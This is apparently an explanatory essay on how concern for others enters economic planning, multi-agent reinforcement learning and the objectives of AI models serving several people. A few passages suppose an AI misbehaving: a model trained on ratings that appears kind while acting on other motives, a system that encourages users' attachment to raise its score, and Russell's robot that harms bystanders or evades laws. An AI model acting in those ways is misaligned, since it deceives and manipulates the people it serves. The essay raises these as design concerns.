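A planner might avoid taking any one generation's side by maximizing a weighted sum of all their overall utilities. Galperti and Strulovici show that it is difficult to do this without making the planner time-inconsistent too. An exception is when G is a straight line. If the planner then gives the overall utility of generation t a weight of r^t, the private utilities get weights of 1, D, D² and so on. With the same numbers, generation 2's private utility gets 0.27 through generation 0, 0.6·0.3 = 0.18 through generation 1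 and 0.36 from its own place in the sum, which add up to 0.81, or D². This planner would have every generation build the wall, because the weighted total, −1 + 0.9·2 = 0.8, is positive.

A planner can have more trouble sticking to a plan when the generations agree. Suppose each generation cares only about the next, with a weight of 0.5. In slides for a talk, *Pure Altruism and Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici consider a planner who discounts overall utility by the same factor for each successive generation. The private utilities of generations 0 to 3 then get weights of 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5. Today the planner values generation 2 at 0.75 of generation 1, but will value them equally once generation 1 is in charge. Later generations get extra weight through double counting, because the planner counts their utility both directly and through the earlier generations who care about them.

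A planner who counts only private utilities avoids this problem but still has to choose the weights. Strotz mentions Frank Ramsey's view that all generations should have equal weight, and objects that this is meaningless when infinitely many generations have to share a limited stock of goods. Any equal share above zero would eventually use up the stock.

Governments often justify overriding time-inconsistent choices by treating them as irrational. Galperti and Strulovici argue that the inconsistency can be a logical consequence of caring directly about every later generation, which weakens the case for intervention. Their argument is a reason not to call Ann irrational, but it doesn't show that her plan should bind Max, because his preferences have the same form as hers and are no less rational.

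## Artificial agents rewarded for other agents' rewards

Economists try to describe the concern people already have for one another, but the designer of an artificial agent has to choose how much it will care about other agents, and whether it will care about their private or overall utility.

### Adding a share of other agents' rewards

Many artificial agents learn from rewards. After each action, a training program scores the result with a number, the reward. The program then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule for choosing actions based on what the agent observes. Actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely, and over many rounds the agent learns to collect a high total reward.

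When agents each learn only from their own rewards, they can all do badly. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses a game called Clean Up to study this. Agents get a reward of 1 for every apple they eat, but apples stop growing when waste fills a river. Cleaning the river brings no reward, so agents trained only on their own rewards rarely do it. A common remedy is to add a share of the other agents' rewards to each agent's own.

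The simplest version adds only basic rewards, the ones an agent would receive if it had no concern for others. These correspond to private utility. If Ann and Ben are now two artificial agents, Ann learns from

U_A = v_A + a·v_B.

The program computes both agents' basic rewards before mixing them, so there is no regress, and the designer can make the weights as large as they like. With two agents and linear concern, Ann makes the same choices as she would if she cared about Ben's overall utility rather than his basic reward.

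Ann's formula ignores whom Ben cares about, which matters once there is a third agent. If Ben puts a weight of 0.5 on Cat's basic reward, he would rather have a tool worth 8 to him and 6 to Cat than one worth 10 to him and nothing to Cat, but Ann brings him the one worth 10. The designer could give Ann her own weight on Cat, but would have to change it whenever Ben's weight changed.

Leaving out Ben's concern for others also has an advantage. If he wished Cat harm, an agent that served his overall utility would help him harm her.

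### Social MDPs

Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2021), in *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs*, designed robots that respond to each other's concern as well. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical description of the task facing a learning agent. It lists the possible states of the world, the available actions, the chance that each action leads to each new state, and the rewards. In a Social MDP, the reward of robot i at level l is

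R_i(l) = r_i(s, a_i, g_i) + Σ_j χ_ij·R̃_j(l − 1) − c(a_i).

The first term rewards robot i for progress towards its physical goal g_i, such as watering a tree, when it takes action a_i in world state s. In the second term, R̃_j is robot i's estimate of robot j's reward, and χ_ij is robot i's concern weight for robot j, which is negative if robot i's goal is to hinder robot j. The last term is the penalty for acting.

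The recursion stops because any reward below level 0 is defined as zero. A level 0 robot therefore has only its physical goal. A level 1 robot can help or hinder others but treats them as if they had only physical goals. A level 2 robot treats the others as level 1 robots, so it can recognise an attempt to help it.

Robots can't see each other's goals or weights. Each starts by treating all possibilities as equally likely, then revises its estimates as it watches the others act.

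Tejwani and colleagues tested the idea with a yellow and a red robot on a 10 by 10 grid. In one scenario, the yellow robot's goal is to water a tree, and the red robot's goal is to help by pushing a watering can to the tree. At level 1, the yellow robot follows the red one around. At level 2, it infers that the red robot is helping and goes to meet it. In another scenario, the red robot keeps the yellow robot from using the can that the yellow robot can move more easily. The level 1 yellow robot keeps trying to use that can, while the level 2 yellow robot switches to the harder one.

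Twelve people watched videos of 98 scenarios, with weights from −2 to 2, and judged what each robot was trying to do. The model's estimates of the robots' social goals correlated with the human judgements at 0.83, compared with 0.76 for an earlier method called inverse planning. These correlations measure agreement about what the videos showed, but not whether the robots helped as much as their weights specified.

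### Where the recursion stops

The cut-off changes how much the agents help. Suppose Ann and Ben have equal weights, and each has estimated the other's correctly. The table shows how much Ann values a gain to Ben, relative to the same gain to herself.

| Level | Both weights 0.5 | Both weights 1 | Both weights 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
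| Exact solution | 0.5 | none | none that makes sense |

The first column repeats the pattern in Samuelson's levels of utility, with the numbering now starting at 0. At weights of 0.5, a level 1 or level 3 Ann would give up 9 units so that Ben gained 20, but a level 2 Ann would refuse. The level 2 agent models Ben more accurately than the level 1 agent does, but its choices are further from the exact solution.

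At level 2, the ratio is a/(1 + a²) when both weights are a. This is never more than 1/2, so two level 2 agents with equal weights value each other's rewards at most half as much as their own. Raising both weights from 1 to 2 makes the agents less generous, because the ratio falls from 1/2 to 2/5.

When the weights are small, the error shrinks as the levels increase. At weights of 2, it persists because the ratio stays at 2 on odd levels and settles near 0.5 on even ones. In 24 of the 98 scenarios, the product of the two weights is 1 or more, so the exact equations have no sensible solution for the levels to approach.

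A Social MDP uses levels both to predict what the other robot will do and to define this robot's reward. For smaller weights, a simple fix is to use the levels only for prediction, where they are needed. Once a robot has estimated the weights, it can solve the linear equations exactly and use the result as its reward.

Deeper levels also require a lot of computation. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) reduces the computation needed for a related problem, in which agents reason about each other's beliefs, by training neural networks to generate likely answers at each level. A similar method might make deeper Social MDPs easier to compute, but it wouldn't stop the ratio from alternating.

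### Later versions

The first Social MDPs could represent only helping and hindering. In *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs* (2022), the same group added competition, coercion and exchange. Twelve people watched 72 scenarios and identified the intended type of interaction 82 percent of the time. The model's accuracy was 73 percent, compared with 46 percent for inverse planning. Competition was the hardest type for both people and the model to recognise.

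In this version, a cooperating robot adds the other's whole estimated reward to its own, giving it a weight of 1. When both robots cooperate, the middle column of the table applies, and at level 2 each values the other only half as much as itself.

Tejwani and colleagues say that level 1 is equivalent to a 1998 model by the economist David Levine, but that level 2 seems to have no counterpart in economics. Their example is helping a player whose own goal is to help a third. However, Bergstrom and Hori had already studied this kind of concern, without limiting the number of levels. The newer contribution is a robot that infers other agents' concern for others from their movements and plans its own movements accordingly.

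*Zero-Shot Linear Combinations of Grounded Social Interactions with Linear Social MDPs* (2023) addresses what its authors call a major drawback of the earlier models, that a helpful robot keeps helping even if the other agent is doing something harmful. In the new model, the robot's attitude depends on which goal it infers the other agent is pursuing, so it might help with watering a tree but interfere with a different goal. This makes the robot paternalistic, in the sense used for people, because it supports only some of the other agent's goals.

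This work went up to level 3. With the same starting positions and goals, the yellow robot briefly competed with the red one at level 1 and cooperated with it at level 2. At level 3 the robots cooperated more, then came into conflict near the end. A designer can therefore change how the robots treat each other by changing the level, while keeping their goals the same.

### Working out concern from behaviour

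A chef who keeps standing in front of the cooking pot may want to cook or may want to stop his colleague from cooking. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) ask when an observer can distinguish such motives. In their model, an agent's reward is its own basic reward plus a weight times the average of the others' basic rewards. The weight can be negative, and it stays the same whoever the others are.

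Watching one group of agents is generally not enough to infer their basic rewards and weights, because different combinations can explain the same behaviour. The remedy is to watch the same agents in different groups. For example, if the chef still blocks the pot when paired with a colleague who has no interest in cooking, spite is a poor explanation.

Villin and Dimitrakakis formalize this as a theorem. Suppose there is one more agent than a group can hold, and we observe each agent in two different groups. If an agent's actions have sufficiently different consequences in its two groups, we can recover its concern weight exactly and its basic rewards up to a constant. The theorem assumes that agents choose with some randomness but favor better actions, and that they know one another's basic rewards.

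Their best practical method first estimates how the agents behave, then searches for rewards that would make this behaviour nearly optimal. They tested it on random games with three players drawn from a pool of four. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, the method's error for the concern weights was 0.024 with data from several groups and 0.352 with data from only one. Two existing methods, which used one group, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313.

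They then simulated a kitchen with three chefs who work in pairs and are all selfish or slightly hostile. They inferred what each chef wanted from the chefs' behaviour, then replaced one chef with an AI partner that had a chosen level of altruism. The remaining chef did almost as well as with a partner that had been given everyone's true rewards. The error was 0.025, compared with 0.330 when the method used observations of only one pair. Separating the motives made this possible, since a partner that copied the chefs' behaviour would have copied their hostility too.

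These simulated agents all followed the formula that the method assumes, but people with nested concern might not. In the earlier example of three friends, Ann valued a gain to either of the others a third as much as her own, but she would value it only a quarter as much if the other two were selfish. Her concern would seem to depend on how selfish the others were, which the formula rules out. This problem doesn't arise with only two people, because nesting doesn't change the ratio.

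### Judging others by oneself

Many methods that add other agents' rewards to an agent's own give each agent direct access to those rewards. Mohamed and colleagues point out that this information is rarely available outside a simulation, since car manufacturers, for example, have no reason to make their cars report their objectives to competitors' cars. In the method they propose, an agent sees what the others observe and do during training, but not their rewards. It learns to predict its own rewards, then uses the same predictions to judge how well the others are doing.

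They tried this in three games. In Escape Room, at least half of the agents have to pull a lever and lose 1 each so that the others can leave and earn 10 each. With five agents, the best total is 17. Agents trained only on their own rewards never learn to pull the lever. The best self-referenced agents reached 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards. The self-referenced agents had learned that leaving earns 10, so they could recognise the benefit to another agent at the door.

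In Clean Up, the method also affected how agents divided the apples and the cleaning. The five agents in the most productive group saw the true rewards and simply valued the others' success. Together they collected 1,530 apples, but the poorest got none, and the two poorest did 96 percent of the cleaning. Self-referenced agents that disliked inequality collected about 12 percent fewer apples, but shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally.

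Agents that saw the true rewards did worse than self-referenced agents with the same dislike of inequality. They judged one another only by past rewards, so an agent that had just eaten seemed far ahead of one that had just cleaned, even though apples were about to grow for the cleaner. The self-referenced agents also used a forecast of what each agent would gain later, so the difference between the groups doesn't show that guessing rewards is better than knowing them.

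When agents could see only part of the map, the forecast misled those that disliked inequality, and their cooperation collapsed. The forecast also reintroduced a form of nesting. An agent makes the forecast by estimating what its own whole objective, including its concern for others, would be worth in the other's position. It therefore treats the others as if they cared about their companions as it does.

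In the third game, Commons Harvest, agents have to leave some apples uneaten so that more will grow. The best self-referenced agents collected twice as much as agents trained only on their own rewards, but less than the best agents that saw the true rewards.

This worked partly because every agent earned rewards for the same things. To test agents with different rewards, Mohamed and colleagues had two of the five agents in Clean Up value an apple at 2 instead of 1. The self-referenced agents still produced about as much as those that saw the true rewards, and divided the returns more evenly. But the agents that valued apples more ate no more of them than the others did, whichever method trained them.

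This was a mild disagreement, since everyone still wanted apples. Suppose instead that Ben earns rewards only for pears and Ann only for apples. Ann's predictions give his pears no value, so she would help him get apples. She would be unintentionally paternalistic, like the people in the Cologne experiment who imposed their own patience on others. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't work for agents whose rewards come from different events. They suggest that an agent could start with its own rewards as a first guess and correct it by watching what the others choose.

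### A proposal for kind machines

*We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (Hewson, 2024) applies a similar assumption to language models. Developers often train these models on human ratings of their answers. Hewson worries that this may teach a model to appear kind while it acts on other motives, and proposes adding a motive to maximise the reward of the person the model is talking to.

The training would work as follows.

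1. The model answers a message.
2. It writes the reply that it expects from the other person.
3. The program swaps the names, so that the other person's messages appear to be the model's own.
4. It scores the conversation with the model's usual reward functions and trains the model on the result.

The method therefore assumes that the person wants what the model wants and would write what the model would write. Hewson calls the first assumption the main limitation and expects it to be far from true. The score is also a doubtful measure of welfare. It depends partly on how much human raters would like the person's reply, and someone with a serious problem may write an angry message that raters would mark down.

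Hewson also mentions the limitation that the model considers only the person it is talking to, who might ask it to be unkind to someone else.

Hewson reports no experiment. Mohamed and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, since agents in their games could cooperate while judging others by their own rewards. But those agents had nearly identical goals, which is much less likely to be true of a language model and its users.

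### A shared goal and a small bonus

Even agents that know each other's rewards and almost share a goal can end up with a terrible result. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example in which two agents each provide part of a service and choose the quality of their part, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part. Each agent's reward is the quality of the whole service, plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower quality. If they choose the same quality, each gets a bonus of 2.

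If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, because it loses 1 in quality and gains 2 in bonus. The other then does best by dropping to 5, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives each 2. Conitzer and Oesterheld write that typical learning methods, in which each agent considers only its own reward, would lead to this equilibrium.

They describe the agents as almost perfectly aligned with people who want high quality. That overstates the alignment when the bonus is 4 and quality only goes up to 7. But the argument also works if quality goes up to 1,000. The bonus is then tiny by comparison, and both agents still end up at 0.

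Adding a share of the other agent's reward would partly help. When both choose the same quality, an agent that drops by 1 gains 1 and reduces the other's reward by 3. A concern weight above 1/3 therefore stops the undercutting, and both choosing 7 becomes an equilibrium. But both choosing any other quality, including 0, is also an equilibrium. Even at a weight of 1, two agents that start at 0 have no reason to move, because neither can improve the service alone.

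## What an AI system should count when people care about each other

When an AI system serves several people, they may already care about one another. The system's designer has to decide whether its objective should include that concern.

Suppose Ann and Ben share an assistant that divides $100 between them. Ann puts a concern weight of 0.5 on Ben's private utility, and Ben cares only about himself. Their private utilities, v_A and v_B, are both logarithmic, so the best division is proportional to the weights in the assistant's objective. If the assistant maximises the sum of private utilities, each gets $50. If it maximises the sum of overall utilities, which is v_A + 1.5·v_B, Ann gets $40 and Ben gets $60. Ann's concern for Ben therefore costs her $10. If she had divided the money herself, she would have kept about $67.

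### Russell's Alice and Bob

In chapter 9 of *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) discusses this problem using a robot, Robbie, that serves only its owner, Harriet. When a meeting clashes with Harriet's anniversary dinner, Robbie delays the plane of the person she is due to meet. If Harriet cared enough about other people, Robbie would avoid harming them, because her concern would be part of what it maximises. If she were indifferent, they would lack this protection, and Russell expects that Robbie would mostly respond to laws by learning to avoid detection.

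A robot that gives everyone equal weight would leave its owner, Harriet, without dinner because people in Somalia need its help more, so nobody would buy one. Russell concludes that the robot needs some loyalty to its owner.

For two people whom Robbie serves equally, Russell writes

U_A = w_A + C_AB·w_B

U_B = w_B + C_BA·w_A.

Here w is a person's "intrinsic well-being", which corresponds to private utility, and the "caring factor" C is a concern weight. Robbie maximises U_A + U_B. In an endnote, Russell mentions that Alice could instead care about Bob's overall utility, but warns that this is circular. If there are only two people and the product of their caring factors is below 1, Robbie's decisions are the same either way, because solving the circular equations only multiplies the sum by a positive constant.

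Russell then considers a selfish Alice and a nice Bob, who is in the same position as Ann. He expects Bob to end up with less well-being than Alice but perhaps more overall happiness. Russell answers the possible objection that this is unfair to Bob by saying that Bob would be at peace with it, and would even resist a transfer from Alice to himself, unless we add a term for resentment to the model.

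The formula doesn't support this answer if Robbie has maximised the sum. When Ann has $40 and Ben has $60, moving a dollar from Ben to Ann adds 1/40 to her private utility, but she loses 0.5/60 because she cares about Ben. She gains 1/60 overall, which is exactly what Ben loses, because a small transfer doesn't change the sum at its maximum. Russell's most persuasive case is a parent and a newborn daughter. But even if Ann put a weight of 2 on Ben, the assistant would give him $75, and she would prefer him to have $67. Ann therefore has a complaint even if she feels no resentment.

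### Envy and malice

Russell also gives Alice an envy coefficient E, which applies when Bob is better off, and a pride coefficient P, which applies when she is. In a version that he calls oversimplified, both act on the difference in well-being:

U_A = w_A + C·w_B − E·(w_B − w_A) + P·(w_A − w_B)

= (1 + E + P)·w_A + (C − E − P)·w_B.

Envy and pride lower the weight Alice puts on Bob, just as malice would, and they also raise the weight she puts on herself. An assistant that adds up overall utilities therefore rewards envy. If Ben has no concern for Ann and an envy coefficient of 0.5, his overall utility is 1.5·v_B − 0.5·v_A. If Ann cares only about herself, the sum is 0.5·v_A + 1.5·v_B, and Ben gets $75 of the $100.

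Russell agrees with Harsanyi that the designers of machines can reasonably exclude malice. He is less sure about envy and pride, because they may be essential to people's self-esteem.

Envy and pride are also hard to separate from weak concern. With C = 0.8 and E = P = 0.1, Alice's weights are 1.2 on herself and 0.6 on Bob. She makes the same choices as she would with a caring factor of 0.5 and no envy or pride. A system that learns only from these choices can't distinguish the two cases, so it can't determine whether to keep a weight of 0.8 or 0.5 if it is meant to remove envy and keep concern.

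### The most generous of five siblings

AI alignment researchers have argued over a larger example with five siblings. One of them, Primus, puts a weight of 0.2 on the overall utility of each of his siblings, while the other four put 0.1 on each of theirs.

If a system solves the equations and adds up the overall utilities, let p be the resulting weight on Primus's private utility and s the weight on each sibling's. Each weight is 1 plus the concern that flows to that person from the others:

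p = 1 + 0.4·s

s = 1 + 0.2·p + 0.3·s.

The solution is p = 1.77 and s = 1.94, so Primus counts about 8 percent less than each of his siblings because he is the most generous. His siblings also end up favouring one another over him, with an effective weight of 0.176 on each other sibling and 0.161 on Primus, because some of their concern for Primus passes through him to the rest.

One side in the debate objects that this punishes altruism. In the extreme case, a perfectly selfish person receives everyone's help and gives nothing back. On this view, a shared objective is a coalition that people should have good reasons to join. If a coalition gives each newcomer half of the weight and its existing members the other half, the first four members end up with weights of 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, in order of joining, which gives people a reason to join last.

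Giving all members equal weight whenever someone joins would remove that incentive, but it would still penalise anyone who already cared about the others. If Ann already weights Ben's private utility equally with her own, and Ben cares only about himself, averaging their utilities gives her private utility a weight of 1/4 and his 3/4. If she had stayed selfish, each would have had a weight of 1/2.

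The other side replies that Primus needs less because he is partly satisfied whenever his siblings do well. If this gives people bad incentives, the group should adjust its strategy without changing its account of what people want.

Ann benefits from Ben's extra $10, but not enough to make up for the $10 she loses. Her overall utility is 5.74 when she has $40 and Ben has $60, compared with 5.87 at an equal split. The reply explains why the sum is larger when Ann has less, but it gives her no reason to accept that sum as the objective.

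Another reply is that leaving out the people Primus cares about disrespects his preferences. Those who objected to punishing altruists accept this and admit that they don't know how to balance the two points.

How much a person loses when the system ignores their concern for others depends on whether they can pass on what they receive. If the assistant gives Ann $50, she can give some of it to Ben, but she can't pass on a hospital appointment or a school place. She loses nothing if she values everyone's private utility as much as her own, because she then wants to maximise the sum of private utilities, as the system does. If the system also counted her concern for Ben, it would give him $67, although she would prefer an equal split.

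### Three rules compared

We need a third person to see the difference between counting direct concern and solving the equations first. Suppose Cat puts a weight of 0.5 on Ann's overall utility and has no direct concern for Ben. Ann still puts a weight of 0.5 on Ben's utility, and Ben still cares only about himself. The assistant divides $100 among the three, and each private utility is again logarithmic.

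| Rule | Ann | Ben | Cat | Best concern weight for Ann to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add private utilities | $33 | $33 | $33 | Makes no difference |
| Add overall utilities, counting only direct concern | $37.50 | $37.50 | $25 | 0.25 |
| Solve for mutual concern, then add | $35 | $41 | $24 | 0.17 |

Ben does best under the third rule because Cat cares about Ann, who cares about him. Some of Ben's gain is Cat's loss, although she may never have heard of him.

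The last column assumes that Cat and Ben report their concern truthfully. Ann's true weight is 0.5, so she gains by understating it under the last two rules. She wants Ben to have some of the money, but the assistant already counts him in his own right and then adds her concern on top. If the assistant ignores claims of ill will, Cat would do best to say that she doesn't care about Ann at all. If it accepted such claims and only Ann and Ben were sharing the $100, Ann could get her favourite division by claiming a weight of −0.5 on Ben.

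Under the first rule, nobody gains by lying about their concern for others, though they may still exaggerate their own needs. But the assistant has to separate each person's private utility from that concern, and Russell notes that people dispute whether anyone can do this neatly. The assistant might find evidence in the choices a person makes when the others are indifferent, which Dziewulski and Woźny use to identify core preferences.

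For the second rule, the assistant also needs to know how much each person cares directly about each of the others. For the third, it needs the whole concern matrix, unless it can measure overall utilities directly, since these already include all the indirect concern.

All three rules require a common scale for different people's utilities, which choices alone don't provide. The scale affects how much money Ann loses by caring about Ben. In the two-person example, one might try to give them an equal say by making each person's weights add up to 1. Ann would then put 2/3 on herself and 1/3 on Ben, while Ben would put all his weight on himself. Adding their weights together gives Ann only $33 and Ben $67.

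### Preferences about others in AI training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that when these people disagree, building the reward becomes a way of aggregating their preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that pooling choices from an unrepresentative group optimises an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences.

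A comparison between two answers doesn't record whose benefit the person had in mind. Ann may choose a cautious answer because she wants caution herself or because she thinks Ben needs it, and the data is the same either way. Pooled comparisons therefore seem to mix private preferences with concern for others, without anyone having decided that they should. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that some people want a behaviour only on request or only when it is age-appropriate, and that a choice between two answers also leaves out these conditions.

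Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose making the aggregation explicit. They describe each person's preferences by a list of numbers, θ, and the trained model's effects by another list of the same length, ψ. A person's welfare is the dot product θ·ψ, the sum of the products of matching entries. Maximising total welfare then means choosing, from all the effects a model could have, the ψ that gives the largest dot product with a weighted average of everyone's θ.

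Their data include people's preferences about who should receive kidneys and donated food. Such choices mainly affect other people, yet each person's θ combines everything they want. If Ann's θ is t_A + 0.5·t_B and Ben's is t_B, where t_A and t_B describe what is good for each of them, the equal-weighted average is 0.5·t_A + 0.75·t_B, so Ben again counts 1.5 times as much as Ann.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also look for strategyproof rules, under which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. One holds a separate vote on each question the model will face and counts only which answer each person prefers, so exaggerating doesn't help. Another, random dictatorship, follows the preferences of one person chosen at random.

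Random dictatorship would remove Ann's reason to hide her concern for Ben, but she would still get less money because of that concern. Her favourite division is $67 for herself and $33 for Ben, while his gives him everything. On average she would get $33 and he would get $67, which leaves her with less than the $40 she gets when the assistant adds up overall utilities.

### Letting concern set only the weights

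*Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori, 2026) gives a principled economic reason to add up private utilities. It studies a society that chooses between lotteries over everyone's outcomes. Individual sovereignty requires society to defer to Ben whenever two lotteries differ only in what happens to him. Mori assumes that individuals and society maximise expected utility, and that nobody cares how their own luck is correlated with other people's. Under these assumptions, society satisfies individual sovereignty if and only if it maximises a weighted sum of people's self-regarding utilities, which here means private utilities, so concern for others can affect only the weights.

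For an AI system, this would rule out acting on Ann's wish that Ben eat more vegetables when the choice affects only him. It also means society may reject something everyone prefers, as with the toy that both parents and their child wanted. Mori contrasts this with a 2026 result by Eden and Piacquadio, who model societies that always respect such agreement and find that concern for others almost entirely determines the social ranking.

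Mori also proposes a way to set the weights. Each person's concern for others implies a ratio between the weights on any two people, and Mori takes the geometric mean of everyone's ratios. This avoids the problem of units, because changing the scale of Ben's utility changes everyone's ratio in the same proportion. But it puts altruists at a disadvantage. Suppose Ann values a gain to Ben 0.5 times as much as her own, and Ben values a gain to her only 0.1 times as much as his. Ann's concern then implies a ratio of Ben's weight to hers of 0.5, Ben's implies a ratio of 10, and the geometric mean is about 2.24. Ben would get $69 of the $100, compared with $58 if the assistant added up overall utilities. If he lowered his weight on Ann to 0.01, he would get about $88. Mori's theorem excludes complete egoists, because it assumes that everyone has at least some concern for everyone else, but it still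 lets someone who is nearly selfish get a large share.

### When people care about the system

People may also become attached to the system itself. The equations suggest two consequences, though both are inferences and not findings about real users.

Suppose a system's objective is the sum of its n users' overall utilities, and each user puts a weight of s on that objective because they want the system to succeed. If they have no other concern for one another, then

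U_S = (the sum of all private utilities) + n·s·U_S.

The loop between users' welfare and the system's success has a sensible solution only if n·s is below 1, where n is the number of users and s is the weight each user gives to the system's success. With a million users, each weight must be less than one in a million. The limit is this low because the system's success includes everyone's welfare, so a user who cares about it indirectly cares about every other user. Below the limit, attachment to the system multiplies the objective by a constant and changes no decision. A designer can avoid the loop by having the system add up users' private utilities, which leave out this attachment.

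Users might instead care about what they take to be the system's own welfare, such as whether it keeps running. If a million users each give this a weight of 0.001, it has a total weight of 1,000 in the sum of overall utilities, even if the designer gave it none. That is as much weight as the private utilities of a thousand people have together.

A system that could influence its users' feelings might then raise its score by encouraging their attachment. Russell describes a similar problem in algorithms that select social media content, which can get more clicks by making people's preferences more predictable. User feedback may not prevent this, since *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reports that pooling feedback can drown out some people's dislike of AI that seeks a relationship with them.

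Russell also hopes that people who deal daily with purely altruistic machines will become more altruistic themselves. They might learn this from the machines' example, but a machine that gave people less whenever they admitted to caring about others would teach them to be less altruistic.

### Helping last and helping on request

An assistant that responds to people's needs often acts after they do, like the parent in the Samaritan's dilemma. Suppose Ann and Ben each have ten hours of work to finish, and the assistant can do eight hours of it. It waits to see what they have done, then evens out what remains. If each does six hours, the assistant finishes the rest. If Ann does only five, nine hours remain, so the assistant does eight and leaves half an hour for each person. Ann ends up working half an hour less than she would have, and Ben works half an hour more.

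If the assistant promised in advance to give each of them four hours, Ann would bear the full consequences of her delay. A designer can build in such a limit before anyone starts work, which may make it more credible than a parent's threat. But the limit has to bind the assistant's later decisions. If the assistant maximises the same objective again at the end, it will break its promise if Ann has fallen behind. A strict limit would also stop the assistant from doing more for Ben if he fell ill.

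Adding up private utilities can make an assistant paternalistic when it acts for one person. If Ann asks for the cheapest flight so she can send Ben the money she saves, an assistant that considers only her private utility might book her a better seat. But the money is hers, and helping Ben is part of what she wants to do with it.

A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to use overall utility when it acts for one person with that person's resources, and private utilities when it divides something several people have a claim to. If Ann asks the assistant to spend one of her four hours on Ben's work, it should do so, but her request doesn't give Ben a larger claim on the remaining hours.
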